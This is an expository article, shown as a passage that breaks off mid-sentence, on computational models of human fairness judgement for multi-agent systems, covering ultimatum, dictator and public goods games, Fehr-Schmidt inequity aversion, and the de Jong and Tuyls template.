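# Computational models of human-like fairness judgement for multi-agent systems

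## Games, agents and how people share

Computational models of fairness judgement are formal rules that software can use to estimate whether people would consider a division of money, time or another resource fair. Designers want them for programs that bargain, schedule or allocate resources alongside people or on their behalf. Most of the ideas, and most of the data on human behaviour, come from economics, where researchers study sharing by having people play small games for money.

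Suppose a program has 100 euros to divide with a stranger, who can accept or refuse its offer. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The program offers 1 euro, since that is better for her than nothing, but she refuses. Using a modern language model instead does not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that some models play close to the selfish benchmark, others share much as people do, and others offer more than half.

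An agent is anything that chooses its own actions to pursue its objectives, so the program and the stranger are both agents. A multi-agent system is several agents acting in one environment. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) gives online auctions, air traffic scheduling and the distribution of goods in large storage facilities as examples. An agent's payoff is what it materially receives from an interaction. Classical game theory often calls this number "utility", but fairness models need to keep the two separate. In these models, utility is how good an outcome is for an agent when its concern for fairness is counted along with its payoff. The stranger gave up 1 euro of payoff by refusing, but if the 99 to 1 split bothered her by more than a euro's worth, refusing still gave her the higher utility.

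Predictions about selfish players usually use the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose between actions at random. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be worse for every player than some other outcome.

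### Dividing a sum of money

The opening case is an instance of the Ultimatum Game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers 1 euro. Authors often call this "the" Nash equilibrium, which is slightly loose because there are others. For example, if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under 40 euros, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40, and neither player gains by changing strategy. But that equilibrium depends on a threat that a purely selfish responder would not carry out. *Social preferences across different populations* uses the more exact term, subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out such empty threats and leaves only the minimal offer.

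Average offers and rejection rates shift with culture and the size of the stakes, but they stay far from the selfish prediction. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. In the 1982 experiment, the average offer was 36.7%, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

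The 16% figure is a share of the offers that proposers actually made, and most proposers avoid making very low ones. Responders reject low offers much more often. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports that responders reject nearly half of offers below 20% of the total, and *Social preferences across different populations* reports that a majority of responders reject offers of 20% or less.

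These rejections mean that even an entirely selfish program needs some model of what people find fair. If half of all responders reject an offer of 20 euros out of 100, a proposer that makes this offer keeps 80 euros half the time. That averages 40 euros, less than the 50 it would get from an even split that nobody refuses. But an even split need not be the most profitable offer. De Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, point out that many people who accept 50 would also have accepted 30. The best offer depends on the responder's acceptance threshold, which the proposer may not know.

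A generous offer is therefore also ambiguous evidence, since the proposer may like fairness or may fear rejection. Oosterbeek and colleagues note that the usual reading combines the two motives. The Dictator Game removes the fear of rejection, because one player, the dictator, divides the 100 euros and the recipient has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything. In experiments, about 64% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 28% of the sum. Proposers in the Ultimatum Game offer more, 40% on average, which suggests that fear of rejection accounts for part of what they offer, but probably not most of it. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different participants.

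In the Nash Bargaining Game, two players claim shares of 100 euros at the same time. If the claims add up to 100 euros or less, each player gets what he or she claimed; if they add up to more, both get nothing. Claims of 60 and 40 pay out in full, claims of 60 and 50 pay nothing, and claims of 45 and 45 leave 10 euros unclaimed. Selfishness gives the players almost no guidance, because any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, including 60 and 40 or 90 and 10. Even the pair in which both players claim the full 100 is an equilibrium, because neither can get anything by asking for less while the other still claims it all. De Jong and colleagues report from experiments published between 1974 and 1995 that people commonly split the money evenly. A shared idea of fairness costs the players nothing in this game and helps each of them predict what the other is likely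 to claim.

### Paying into a common pool

The Public Goods Game involves a group, and the players have to produce the money before they can share it. Take four players with 10 euros each. Each decides how much to put into a common pool; the experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, whoever paid in. A euro in the pool becomes 2 euros, of which the contributor gets back only 50 cents. One player's earnings then look like this:

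| | The other three pay in 10 each | The other three pay in nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Keeps 10 | 25 | 10 |

Keeping the money earns 5 euros more in either column, so selfish players all keep it and finish with 10 euros each. If they had all paid in, each would have finished with 20. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) state the general condition in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. With a multiplier M and N players, each euro paid in returns M/N euros to the person who paid it. The dilemma arises when M is less than N but greater than 1, since otherwise the group gains nothing from the pool.

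Again people do better than the selfish prediction, though less steadily. Laboratory groups have commonly contributed between 40% and 60% of the possible total. De Jong and Tuyls write that when the same group plays repeatedly, players typically begin fairly cooperatively, notice that those who contributed less earned more, and lower their own contributions until little cooperation remains, unless the rules let them punish one another. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, describes many participants as conditional cooperators, whose contributions rise and fall with what they expect the group to contribute on average. A few free-riders can therefore lower the contributions of people who would willingly have kept contributing.

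How much people contribute also depends heavily on the details of the game. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, and in games without punishment people contributed about 73% of their money. That is higher than the older laboratory range, but some of their games let players chat, and some started with everyone's money in the pool, so players had to withdraw it to keep it. Zelmer (2003) had already found in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, which covered 27 studies and 711 groups, that communication, a higher return per unit contributed and stable group membership all raise contributions, while experienced participants and unequal starting sums lower them. Building 73%, or 50%, into a software agent as the human rate of cooperation would therefore be a mistake.

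The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which more than 100,000 people in 125 countries each made a single choice. They could take 100 dollars, or take 70 and trigger a 400-dollar donation to fight global warming if an unknown partner also took 70. A participant who cared only about money would take the 100. 69% cooperated by taking the 70, but on average participants expected only 47% of others to do so. Because the donation went to a climate cause rather than to the players, the result reflects concern about the climate as well as willingness to cooperate. The gap between 69% and 47% still matters because people who expect others to cooperate are more likely to cooperate themselves.

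### Preferring, judging and acting

Experiments on these games often conflate three things that a designer has to distinguish: preferring a fair outcome, judging whether an outcome is fair, and acting on that judgement. A proposer who offers 50 of 100 euros only because she fears rejection acts fairly without any preference for fairness. A dictator who keeps all 100 may agree that an even split would have been fair. A responder who badly needs 20 euros may accept an offer that he considers outrageous. A bystander can judge the outcome without having any money at stake.

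Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured judgements rather than behaviour. They asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate each of the 11 ways of dividing 10 pounds in whole pounds in a Dictator Game, on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common answer, so they had reason to report what they took the shared standard to be rather than their own opinion. The even split scored highest, both when a person divided the money and when a language model did so on a person's behalf. People playing the dictator for real give about 28%, so a model fitted to either the shared standard or actual behaviour will mispredict the other.

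Rejections are also an imperfect measure of judgement. In a second experiment by Niszczota and Antoniou, 1,505 people in the US judged rejecting a low Ultimatum Game offer about equally appropriate whether a person or a language model had made it. They did find it more acceptable to reject a language model's offer than a person's when the offer gave the responder more than half. People's behaviour, however, seems to depend on who or what makes the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou cite experiments in which people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI system, and Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. By contrast, the review *How social cognition can inform social decision making* reports that in older research people rejected unfair offers more often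 from humans than from computers, perhaps because a human, unlike a fixed program, can learn from a rejection. The findings may differ because a language model acting for someone looks like that person's way of dodging blame for a low offer, which an old laboratory computer did not. Nobody has settled this, but whatever the explanation, people can reject the same split at different rates while their stated judgement of it hardly changes.

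A variant of the Ultimatum Game called the impunity game helps to separate judging an offer from punishing the proposer. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* contrasts the two games. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer keeps his share. If the stranger in the opening case refused 1 euro under these rules, the program would still keep 99. Someone who rejects such an offer in the Ultimatum Game but accepts it in the impunity game probably finds it equally unfair in both, and accepts because refusing would no longer punish the proposer. A program that treats every acceptance as approval will misjudge what people like her think is fair.

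### Describing people and controlling programs

De Jong and colleagues divide the models by purpose. A descriptive model explains or predicts how people judge and act. A prescriptive model, which they also call a computational model, controls what an artificial agent does. The same formula can serve both purposes, but the criteria for success differ. A descriptive model of the Public Goods Game should reproduce the decline in people's contributions over repeated rounds, whereas the designer of a system that shares bandwidth among programs wants to prevent such a decline.

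There are also practical obstacles to using descriptive models. De Jong and Tuyls observe that many cover abstract games with only two actions, cooperate or defect, whereas an agent in a real application may have to choose an amount from a continuous range. Many also assume that agents learn by copying whoever is doing well. Software agents more often learn individually from their own rewards, so a mechanism that produces fair behaviour among imitators may not produce it among software agents.

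Research on fairness predates multi-agent systems. In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams developed equity theory, which holds that people compare the ratio of what they put in to what they get out with other people's ratios, and feel wronged when the ratios differ. Economists took up fairness because their predictions failed. Nash took part in a 1952 study of people playing games, in which the participants did not find the equilibria. Contemporaries thought the study a failure, but de Jong and colleagues count it among the first signs that fairness matters to human players. By the 1990s behavioural economists were including fairness in the utility function. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model accounted for whether the other player's intentions were kind. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a simpler model based on inequity aversion, the willingness to give up payoff to reduce differences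 between one's own payoff and other people's.

Katja Verbeeck and colleagues drew on Fehr and Schmidt's model to balance fairness against performance among software agents, using the sharing of computing load as a test case. In a 2008 survey, de Jong and colleagues then presented economists' descriptive models alongside the first prescriptive ones and extended the Ultimatum Game to more than two players. Two years later, de Jong and Tuyls studied social dilemmas in open systems, where agents designed by others can enter at any time and may exploit the fair ones.

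## What a usable model must do, and the parts it is built from

In an open system, a designer cannot count on other people's agents to behave fairly, so a fair agent needs a way to protect itself. De Jong and Tuyls set three requirements for a model that could provide this protection. It should be based on game theory, agents should be able to compute with it, and it should let them keep one another fair using the methods people use.

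A model based on game theory lists the agents, the actions each can take, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. A designer can then work out what a selfish agent would do and compare it with what a fair agent would do.

Computational applicability is harder to achieve, and many models from economics lack it. De Jong and colleagues point out that Rabin's 1993 model needs an explicit representation of the players' intentions and covers only two players. Other formulas are easy to calculate but give a learning program no indication of how to improve. Suppose a responder accepts 28 euros out of 100 but nothing less. A program that demands 80 euros and then 95 gets nothing both times, so it can't tell that 80 was closer to a deal. Utility functions based on inequity aversion have large flat regions like this, and de Jong and Tuyls had to adjust theirs before their agents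 could learn from it.

The human methods they have in mind are altruistic punishment and withholding action. Altruistic punishment means paying a cost to reduce the payoff of someone who acted unfairly, with no material return. Withholding action means refusing to interact with an agent that has behaved unfairly. De Jong and Tuyls concede that these may not be the most important methods people use, and say they chose them because earlier simulations had found them effective. To use them, an agent must be able to answer three questions:

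1. Is this distribution of payoffs fair to me?
2. Am I willing to pay to punish that agent?
3. Do I want to interact with that agent?

### The case against maximising a collective utility function

A designer might try to avoid all this by having every agent maximise a collective utility function, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into one number for how good the outcome is for the group. De Jong and Tuyls use the example of the Nash product, which multiplies the agents' utilities together and so favours outcomes where total utility is high and evenly spread.

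De Jong and Tuyls apply the Nash product to a Public Goods Game in which two players have 10 euros each and can pay in all or nothing. The pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If only one player pays in, the pool grows to 15 and each player receives 7.5, so the contributor loses 2.5 and the other player gains 7.5. If both pay in, the pool grows to 30 and each player gains 5. Since the Nash product normally applies only to utilities of zero or more, de Jong and Tuyls replace the loss of 2.5 with 0.

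| | Gains and losses | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays in | 0 and 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| One pays in | −2.5 and 7.5 | 0 × 7.5 = 0 |
| Both pay in | 5 and 5 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

The product correctly ranks mutual contribution as the best outcome. But it gives the same score to a game in which nobody contributes and a game in which one player exploits the other, because the contributor's loss does not affect the score.

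De Jong and Tuyls accept that a good function can identify the right outcome, but they see problems when a designer tries to use one. The first arises in open systems, where an agent built by someone else has no reason to maximise the group's score. It can keep its 10 euros, collect 7.5 from the contributor's payment and leave.

Even agents under the designer's control may not reach the best outcome, because its score of 25 gives them no incentive to choose it. A simple learner that sees only its own payoff finds that when the other player pays in, it gains 7.5 by keeping its money and only 5 by paying in too. In de Jong and Tuyls's simulations of the game, a punished agent loses 3, so one that is punished for exploiting a contributor is left with 4.5, less than the 5 it would have gained by contributing. An agent can learn this from its own payoffs, without computing Nash products, no matter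 who built it. This seems the most convincing part of their case.

Someone also has to choose the function, and with the wrong choice, exploitation can rank as the best outcome. The k-rank dictator function scores an outcome by the utility of the agent in k-th place, counting up from the worst off. With k set to 1, the best outcome in the example is for both players to contribute, since the worse-off player then gains 5. With k set to 2, only the better-off player's utility counts, and one-sided exploitation wins with 7.5. Formal axioms can guide the choice, but their relevance to a social dilemma is often unclear. The Nash product, for example, ranks outcomes in the same order even if one agent switches to counting its utility in cents, and de Jong and Tuyls see no obvious reason why that should matter in a Public Goods Game. They admit that their own approach leaves a similar choice open,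 because somebody must pick a utility function for each agent, but reply that data on human behaviour can guide that decision. This helps only where such data exist and the designer wants agents to behave as people do.

Their argument about the amount of computation is weaker, at least for this game, because the highest product can be found without checking every combination. Two players with two actions each produce four combinations, and n players with m actions each produce m to the power n. Ten players who can each pay in any whole number of euros from 0 to 10 produce almost 26 billion. But the group's total gain is highest when everyone pays in everything, and the gains are then equal, so their product must also be highest there. The argument is stronger for allocation problems without such a pattern.

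De Jong and Tuyls do not offer their approach as a replacement for formal work on welfare or expect it to work everywhere. Their counterexample is the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers separately name a value for their lost luggage. Both receive the lower figure, plus 2 dollars for the traveller who named it and minus 2 dollars for the other. Selfish reasoning leads both to claim the minimum, because each earns more by going just below the other, yet people usually claim close to the maximum. The game offers no chance to punish, and inequity aversion does not adequately explain this behaviour.

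### The template

The template is a general design that meets the three requirements while leaving the details open. Its central part is a utility function, which the designer supplies. The agent uses this function to calculate the utility of an outcome, then compares it with its non-participation value, the utility it would get by staying out of the interaction. De Jong and Tuyls write these as u<sub>i</sub> and u<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup> for agent i. The agent agrees with the outcome if u<sub>i</sub> is at least as high as u<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>, and otherwise counts as exploited.

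The player who paid in 10 euros while the other paid nothing has lost 2.5 euros and is 10 behind. Suppose her utility is her payoff minus 0.6 for every euro by which the other player is ahead of her, where 0.6 is her alpha, the weight she puts on having less than others. Her utility is then −2.5 − 6 = −8.5. If she had stayed out, neither player would have gained or lost anything and her utility would have been 0, so she has been exploited.

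To decide whether to punish, she compares her utility with and without the punishment. If she spends 1 euro to take 3 from the other player, she will be 3.5 euros down and he will be 4.5 up. The gap of 8 gives her a utility of −3.5 − 4.8 = −8.3, which is slightly better than the −8.5 she gets without punishing, so she punishes. If her alpha were below 0.5, she would not, because closing the gap by 2 euros would be worth less to her than the euro she spent. A selfish player would never punish, because punishment brings no material return. The template can explain why she does, because it counts the smaller gap as a gain in her utility.

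The decision to withdraw works the same way. If she expects the other player to keep his money again, taking part gives her −8.5 and staying away gives her 0, so she stays away.

De Jong and Tuyls also define fairness for a whole interaction. An interaction among n agents is fair with an error margin ε, a number between 0 and 1, if no more than εn of them are exploited:

|{i : u<sub>i</sub> < u<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>}| ≤ εn

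With ten agents and an ε of 0.1, an interaction still counts as fair if one agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. De Jong and Tuyls set ε to 0 in their work on the Ultimatum Game, so that a single exploited agent can reject the division. Larger values of ε need care because the definition considers only the number of exploited agents, not how much they lose. With ten agents and ε at 0.1, an interaction is fair if one agent loses everything, but unfair if two agents each end up a cent worse off.

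### An acceptable outcome may still be unfair

The non-participation value is a low threshold for fairness. If the responder in a 100-euro Ultimatum Game has the same alpha of 0.6, an offer of 27 leaves her 46 behind, for a utility of 27 − 27.6 = −0.6, and she refuses it. An offer of 28 leaves her 44 behind, for a utility of 28 − 26.4 = 1.6, and she accepts. The template's test therefore counts both a 72 to 28 split and an even split as fair to her. De Jong and Tuyls regard this as an advantage, since their agents can maximise profit against people without being "overly fair". That is reasonable for a program that bargains on its owner's behalf. But the test measures whether an outcome is acceptable, and people accept many outcomes that they consider unfair.

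*Egocentric Fairness Perception* (Bediou and Scherer, 2014) found that people accepted splits even when they rated them as less fair. Students in Geneva solved sums to build up a pot of money with a partner, who was in fact simulated, and then played an Ultimatum Game over it. The experimenters set each student's contribution to about a quarter of the pot in some rounds and nearly three quarters in others. When students had produced most of the pot, they rated an even split as less fair than when they had produced little, but accepted it just as readily. When they had produced little, they gave lower fairness ratings to a split in proportion to contributions, but still accepted it. They refused in large numbers only when offered 10% of the pot, which neither equality nor proportionality could justify. Only 34 students gave usable data, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a model fitted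 to their acceptances would have missed most of the differences in their judgements.

The impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses, is a harder test because the non-participation value changes. If the program offers 1 euro and keeps 99, refusing leaves the responder 99 euros behind, with a utility of −59.4. Accepting leaves her 98 euros behind with 1 euro in hand, for a utility of −57.8. She does better by accepting, so the template classes the offer as fair. It classes the same offer as exploitation in the ordinary Ultimatum Game, where refusing would leave both players with nothing and give her a utility of 0.

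People's fairness ratings show the opposite effect. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports the choices of 32 people who each received 24 unequal offers under each set of rules. Acceptance rose, as the template would predict, from an average of 8.7 offers in the Ultimatum Game to 13.5 in the impunity game. But participants later rated the offers less fair in the impunity game. They also refused about 10 of the 24 offers in that game, although the calculation above implies that they should have refused none. The equal split also scored lower in the impunity game, so participants may have been rating the rules as well as the division. Still, using the template to judge these offers would give the wrong direction for the effect of the rules on fairness.

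The template also cannot represent a bystander's judgement. All three questions are about the agent itself, and a bystander does not participate, so her utility always equals her non-participation value and the test returns "fair" whatever happens. Changing the threshold would not help, because the utility function can give her the same value for a division that most people would condemn and one that most would approve. If two people divide 100 euros 99 to 1, a bystander with nothing is 99 behind one of them and 1 behind the other. If they divide it evenly, she is 50 behind each. The gaps total 100 in both cases, so a formula that adds them up gives her the same utility.

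### Perceived fairness and verification

Beyond the three requirements, Hosseini (2024) argues in *The Fairness Fair* that fairness criteria should match the judgements people actually make, and that the people affected should find systems built on those criteria acceptable and be able to check the results. Hosseini is writing for researchers who study how to divide indivisible goods, but the argument applies equally to the template.

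Hosseini distinguishes "fair for me" from "fair for all" with an example. Three people take turns choosing one of four items, and the first person also gets the item left over. She values her two items at 16, and the other two people value their single items at 8 and 11. She envies nobody, so the outcome is fair for her, but she may well think it unfair to the others. Having a stake may also affect her judgement, so Hosseini wants to know how the same person would judge the division as a bystander. One related proposal counts a person's envy only if enough other people agree that they would feel it in his place.

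Making an allocation seem fair can conflict with letting people check it. Hosseini cites an experiment that compared two ways of dealing with envy. One hid a few items so that people saw nothing to envy. The other showed them every item but left envy that would disappear only if they imagined one item gone from someone else's share. People rated the allocations with hidden items as fairer. A program designed only to be perceived as fair could therefore do well by hiding information.

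People may not notice when they are getting a worse deal, as a marketplace that Anthropic ran among its staff shows. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of 100 dollars, and agents running on the company's Claude models did all the negotiating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. In a parallel experiment that the company kept secret from participants, some people had a stronger model and others a weaker one. Those with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes, and those with the weaker one did not realise that they were losing out. Many participants were enthusiastic, and some said they would pay for such a service, so any measure based on complaints or refusals would have detected little wrong.

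The template cannot detect this kind of disadvantage either, because de Jong and Tuyls assume that each agent knows what the others received. The assumption is harmless in their games, but in a market with private deals, an agent that sees only its own payoff cannot tell how far behind it is. Giving it that information has a drawback, since checking that nobody has reason to envy anyone else means revealing everyone's share. Hosseini suggests letting people inspect a few randomly chosen shares instead, but does not know whether they would trust the result.

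### Scoring outcomes from the outside

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) treats fairness as something an outsider judges, so nobody in the scenario has to accept the outcome. A metamodel is a framework for writing down models, in this case definitions of fairness. This one has four ingredients: a set of agents, a set of resources, attributes of the agents (such as how much each one needs) and attributes of the resources (such as how much each one is worth). An outcome is a list of who receives what, and a fairness measure assigns each possible outcome a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

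In Mendez and Kampik's first example, six people apply for a subsidy that comes in three sizes, worth 10, 20 and 30. Several people can receive the same size. Alice and David need 10, Bob and Eve need 20, and Carol and Frank need 30. Mendez and Kampik begin with a rule that ignores need and counts an outcome as fair if everyone receives at least one of the two larger sizes. Giving all six people 30 satisfies this rule, but it rules out giving 30 to Alice and David, 20 to Bob and Eve, and 10 to Carol and Frank.

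They go on to define three better-known rules. Under equality, everyone receives the same amount. Under equity, everyone receives at least what he or she needs, and under strict equity exactly that. Their example stops at two outcomes, but a third, in which each person receives exactly what he or she needs, brings out how the rules differ:

| Rule | All six receive 30 | Those who need least receive most | Each receives the amount needed |
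|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two larger sizes | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Equality | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Equity | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Strict equity | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |

The last two outcomes have the same total cost, 120, and contain the same six amounts. They differ only in which name is attached to each amount. Any formula that uses only the amounts must give both outcomes the same score, so a model meant to take need into account must store it as separate information.

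Under the framework, a designer must also specify who the agents are, which can matter as much as the choice of rule. Mendez and Kampik use the example of Australia's child care subsidy, which cost 3.89 billion Australian dollars in the last quarter of 2024. Dividing it equally would give about 1,275 dollars a month to each family if the agents are families, or about 896 dollars a month to each child if they are children. A family with one child would prefer the first division, and a family with three would prefer the second.

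De Jong and Tuyls's test for a fair interaction can be written as an AR measure if someone supplies each agent's alpha and non-participation value as attributes. The measure returns 1 if no more than εn agents fall below their non-participation values, and 0 otherwise. The AR metamodel does not represent what happens before or after the verdict. An outcome records who received what, but not who proposed it or what else they could have proposed, and no agent acts in response. Mendez and Kampik also leave out functions that take several agents at once, so a scenario cannot directly represent a fact about a pair of people, such as that Bob is Alice's cousin.

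Mendez and Kampik have not tested the framework in a real case study, and most of their examples are deliberately simple. Their software, Tiles, lets a designer assemble a measure from small blocks, and a proof checker can verify code written in the language it uses. This partly meets Hosseini's demand for verification, but it mainly helps experts. They acknowledge that the notation may be hard to read and that its readability still needs study.

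### The parts of a model

To judge divisions roughly as people do and act on its judgements, a program needs the template's provision for responding to unfairness, which the AR metamodel lacks. It also needs the AR metamodel's support for almost any standard of fairness, because the template has only one. Neither design has a separate component for intentions.

| Component | What it does | Requirement it mainly serves | Place in the template |
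|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff comparison | Turns everyone's payoffs into a utility for one agent | Game-theoretic footing | The designer supplies it as the utility function |
| Claims | Adjusts the comparison for need, merit or a higher price paid | Perceived fairness | Only if the designer writes it into the utility function |
| Intentions | Separates a mean offer from one the proposer could not avoid | Perceived fairness | Only if the designer writes it into the utility function |
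| Standard | Draws the line between fair and unfair, for those affected or for outsiders | Perceived fairness and verification | The non-participation value, for those affected only |
| Response | Decides whether to accept, punish or stay away | Support for human fairness mechanisms | Built in |
| Learning | Adjusts behaviour in the light of experience | Computational applicability | De Jong and Tuyls add a learning algorithm that works on utility |

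## Comparing one's payoff with others'

For the utility function that the template requires, de Jong and colleagues start from the one that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed for people. In research on software agents it goes by the name Homo Egualis. For agent i in a group of n, with x standing for payoffs, it reads:

u<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>/(n − 1) × Σ max(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β<sub>i</sub>/(n − 1) × Σ max(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>, 0)

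The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second adds up how far ahead each richer agent is, divides by the number of other agents, and multiplies by alpha. The third does the same with how far behind each poorer agent is, using beta as the weight. Both sums run over all the other agents j.

Suppose three people receive 50, 30 and 10 euros, and the one with 30 has an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3. She is 20 behind one person and 20 ahead of the other, so her utility is 30 − (0.6/2) × 20 − (0.3/2) × 20 = 21. If all three had received 30, her utility would have been 30. Dividing by n − 1, which is 2 here, keeps the balance between money and fairness the same in a group of ten as in a pair. The function is also self-centred, meaning that the gaps between her payoff and each of the others' lower her utility, but the gap between the other two doesn't affect it.

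Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is no larger than alpha, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They rely on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank pairs of payoffs for themselves and someone else. They also keep beta between 0 and 1. A negative beta would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games they study. With a beta of 1, a person would be willing to throw away a euro just to be one euro less ahead, which seems very implausible.

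α has no upper limit. Someone who is behind and spends 1 euro to destroy d euros of a richer opponent's money loses 1 in payoff and narrows the gap by d − 1, so the move is worthwhile if d is at least (1 + α)/α. With an α of 4, destroying 1.25 euros is enough. With an α of 0.6, the minimum is 2.67 euros, which is why the exploited contributor in the Public Goods Game found it worth spending 1 euro to destroy 3.

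### The smallest acceptable share

In the Ultimatum Game, let s be the share of the money that the responder is offered, and suppose it is less than half. The proposer then has 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. If she accepts, her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With an alpha of 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/2.2, or 27.3% of the total, which is why the responder in the earlier example refused 27 euros and accepted 28. An alpha of one third gives a threshold of 20%, and an alpha of 0.75 gives 30%. The threshold stays below 50% for any alpha, so the model predicts that nobody refuses an even split. It also predicts that nobody refuses more than half, because with beta below 1 the discomfort of being ahead is always smaller than the payoff, so accepting is better than refusing and getting zero.

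A responder accepts an offer of s only if her alpha is no higher than s/(1 − 2s), so responders with an alpha up to one third accept an offer of 20%, and those with an alpha up to 2 accept 40%. Because this limit rises with the offer, the model accounts for rejections becoming rarer as offers rise. A proposer who doesn't know the responder's alpha but knows its distribution in the population can calculate the chance that each offer will be accepted.

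De Jong and colleagues extended the calculation to a game in which players take portions of a sum R one after another and the last player gets whatever remains. A division stands only if nobody's utility is negative. Suppose the last player gets x, less than anyone else. The others have R − x between them. If they had only x each, they would have (n − 1)x, so the gaps between them and her add up to R − nx. Her utility is x − α(R − nx)/(n − 1), and she accepts when

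x ≥ α/(αn + n − 1) × R

For two players, this is the same formula as before. With an alpha of 0.6, it gives 0.6/3.8, or 15.8% of the total, for three players and 4% for ten. The threshold falls faster than the equal share. The last of two players accepts as little as 55% of an equal share, the last of three 47%, and the last of ten 40%. In a pair, the one person she compares herself with gets every euro she lacks, whereas in a larger group that money is spread among many people.

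De Jong and colleagues conclude that if the player with the least accepts, everyone else will too. This is true when all players have the same alpha, but it can fail when their alphas differ, so a program that deals with a mixed group has to check every member. For example, if 100 euros is divided into 60, 24 and 16, a last player with an alpha of 0.6 accepts her 16. A middle player with an alpha of 1.5 refuses, because being 36 behind the first player lowers his utility by 27, more than the 24 he receives.

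The same threshold can reduce the number of equilibria in the Nash Bargaining Game, where any two claims that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, let players see the resulting division and reject it, which leaves everyone with nothing. If both players have an alpha of 0.6, claims of 60 and 40 are still an equilibrium, but claims of 90 and 10 are not.

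### When a proposer shares equally

Beta matters for the person who is ahead. A proposer who gives away one more euro loses 1 in payoff, but her lead shrinks by 2, because she has one less and the responder has one more. The smaller lead is worth 2β to her. If beta is above 0.5, giving is worth more than it costs, and she carries on until the split is even. If beta is below 0.5, she keeps as much as the responder will let her. Her utilities for three splits that a responder with an alpha of 0.6 would accept are:

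| Proposer keeps | Responder gets | Utility with beta 0.3 | Utility with beta 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
| 72 | 28 | 58.8 | 45.6 |

The switch at 0.5 is abrupt because each additional euro of inequality lowers utility by the same amount. In the Dictator Game, where the recipient cannot refuse, the model predicts that people give either half or nothing, unless their beta is exactly 0.5. An average gift of 28% could come from a mixture of people who give half and people who give nothing. But Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that dictator experiments suggest a sizeable group of people whose dislike of being ahead is nonlinear. If each additional euro of lead bothered a dictator more than the last, she could choose to give 20% or 30%.

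Giving to any one player requires a higher beta when there are more players. In a game with n players, giving one person a euro narrows the gap with that person by 2 and the gap with each of the others by 1, for a total of n. The model divides this total by n − 1, so the gift is worthwhile only if beta exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is two thirds for three players and 0.9 for ten.

### Why fair-minded agents can look selfish

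Fehr and Schmidt wanted one function to explain why people bargain fairly in pairs yet accept very unequal results in markets. In a 1991 experiment by Roth and colleagues in four countries, nine proposers competed to make a deal with a single responder. Within about six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. A proposer who dislikes earning less than others can't prevent this by offering little, because another proposer will win the deal and he will still end up behind. Offering slightly more at least gives him a chance of earning something.

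Competition among responders has a similar effect. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) describes a proposer who offers 3% of the money to two responders, one of whom gets it if either accepts. Suppose the sum is 100 euros and one responder, with an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3, expects the other to accept. If she refuses, she gets nothing, the others get 97 and 3, and her utility is −30. If she accepts and wins the draw, her utility is 3 − 28.2 − 0.45 = −25.65. She accepts, although she would have turned down anything under 27 as the only responder. A program that estimated her alpha from this choice would classify her as indifferent to fairness.

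### Two rival formulas

The model of Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, also combines a person's own payoff with a comparison, but the comparison is with the group as a whole:

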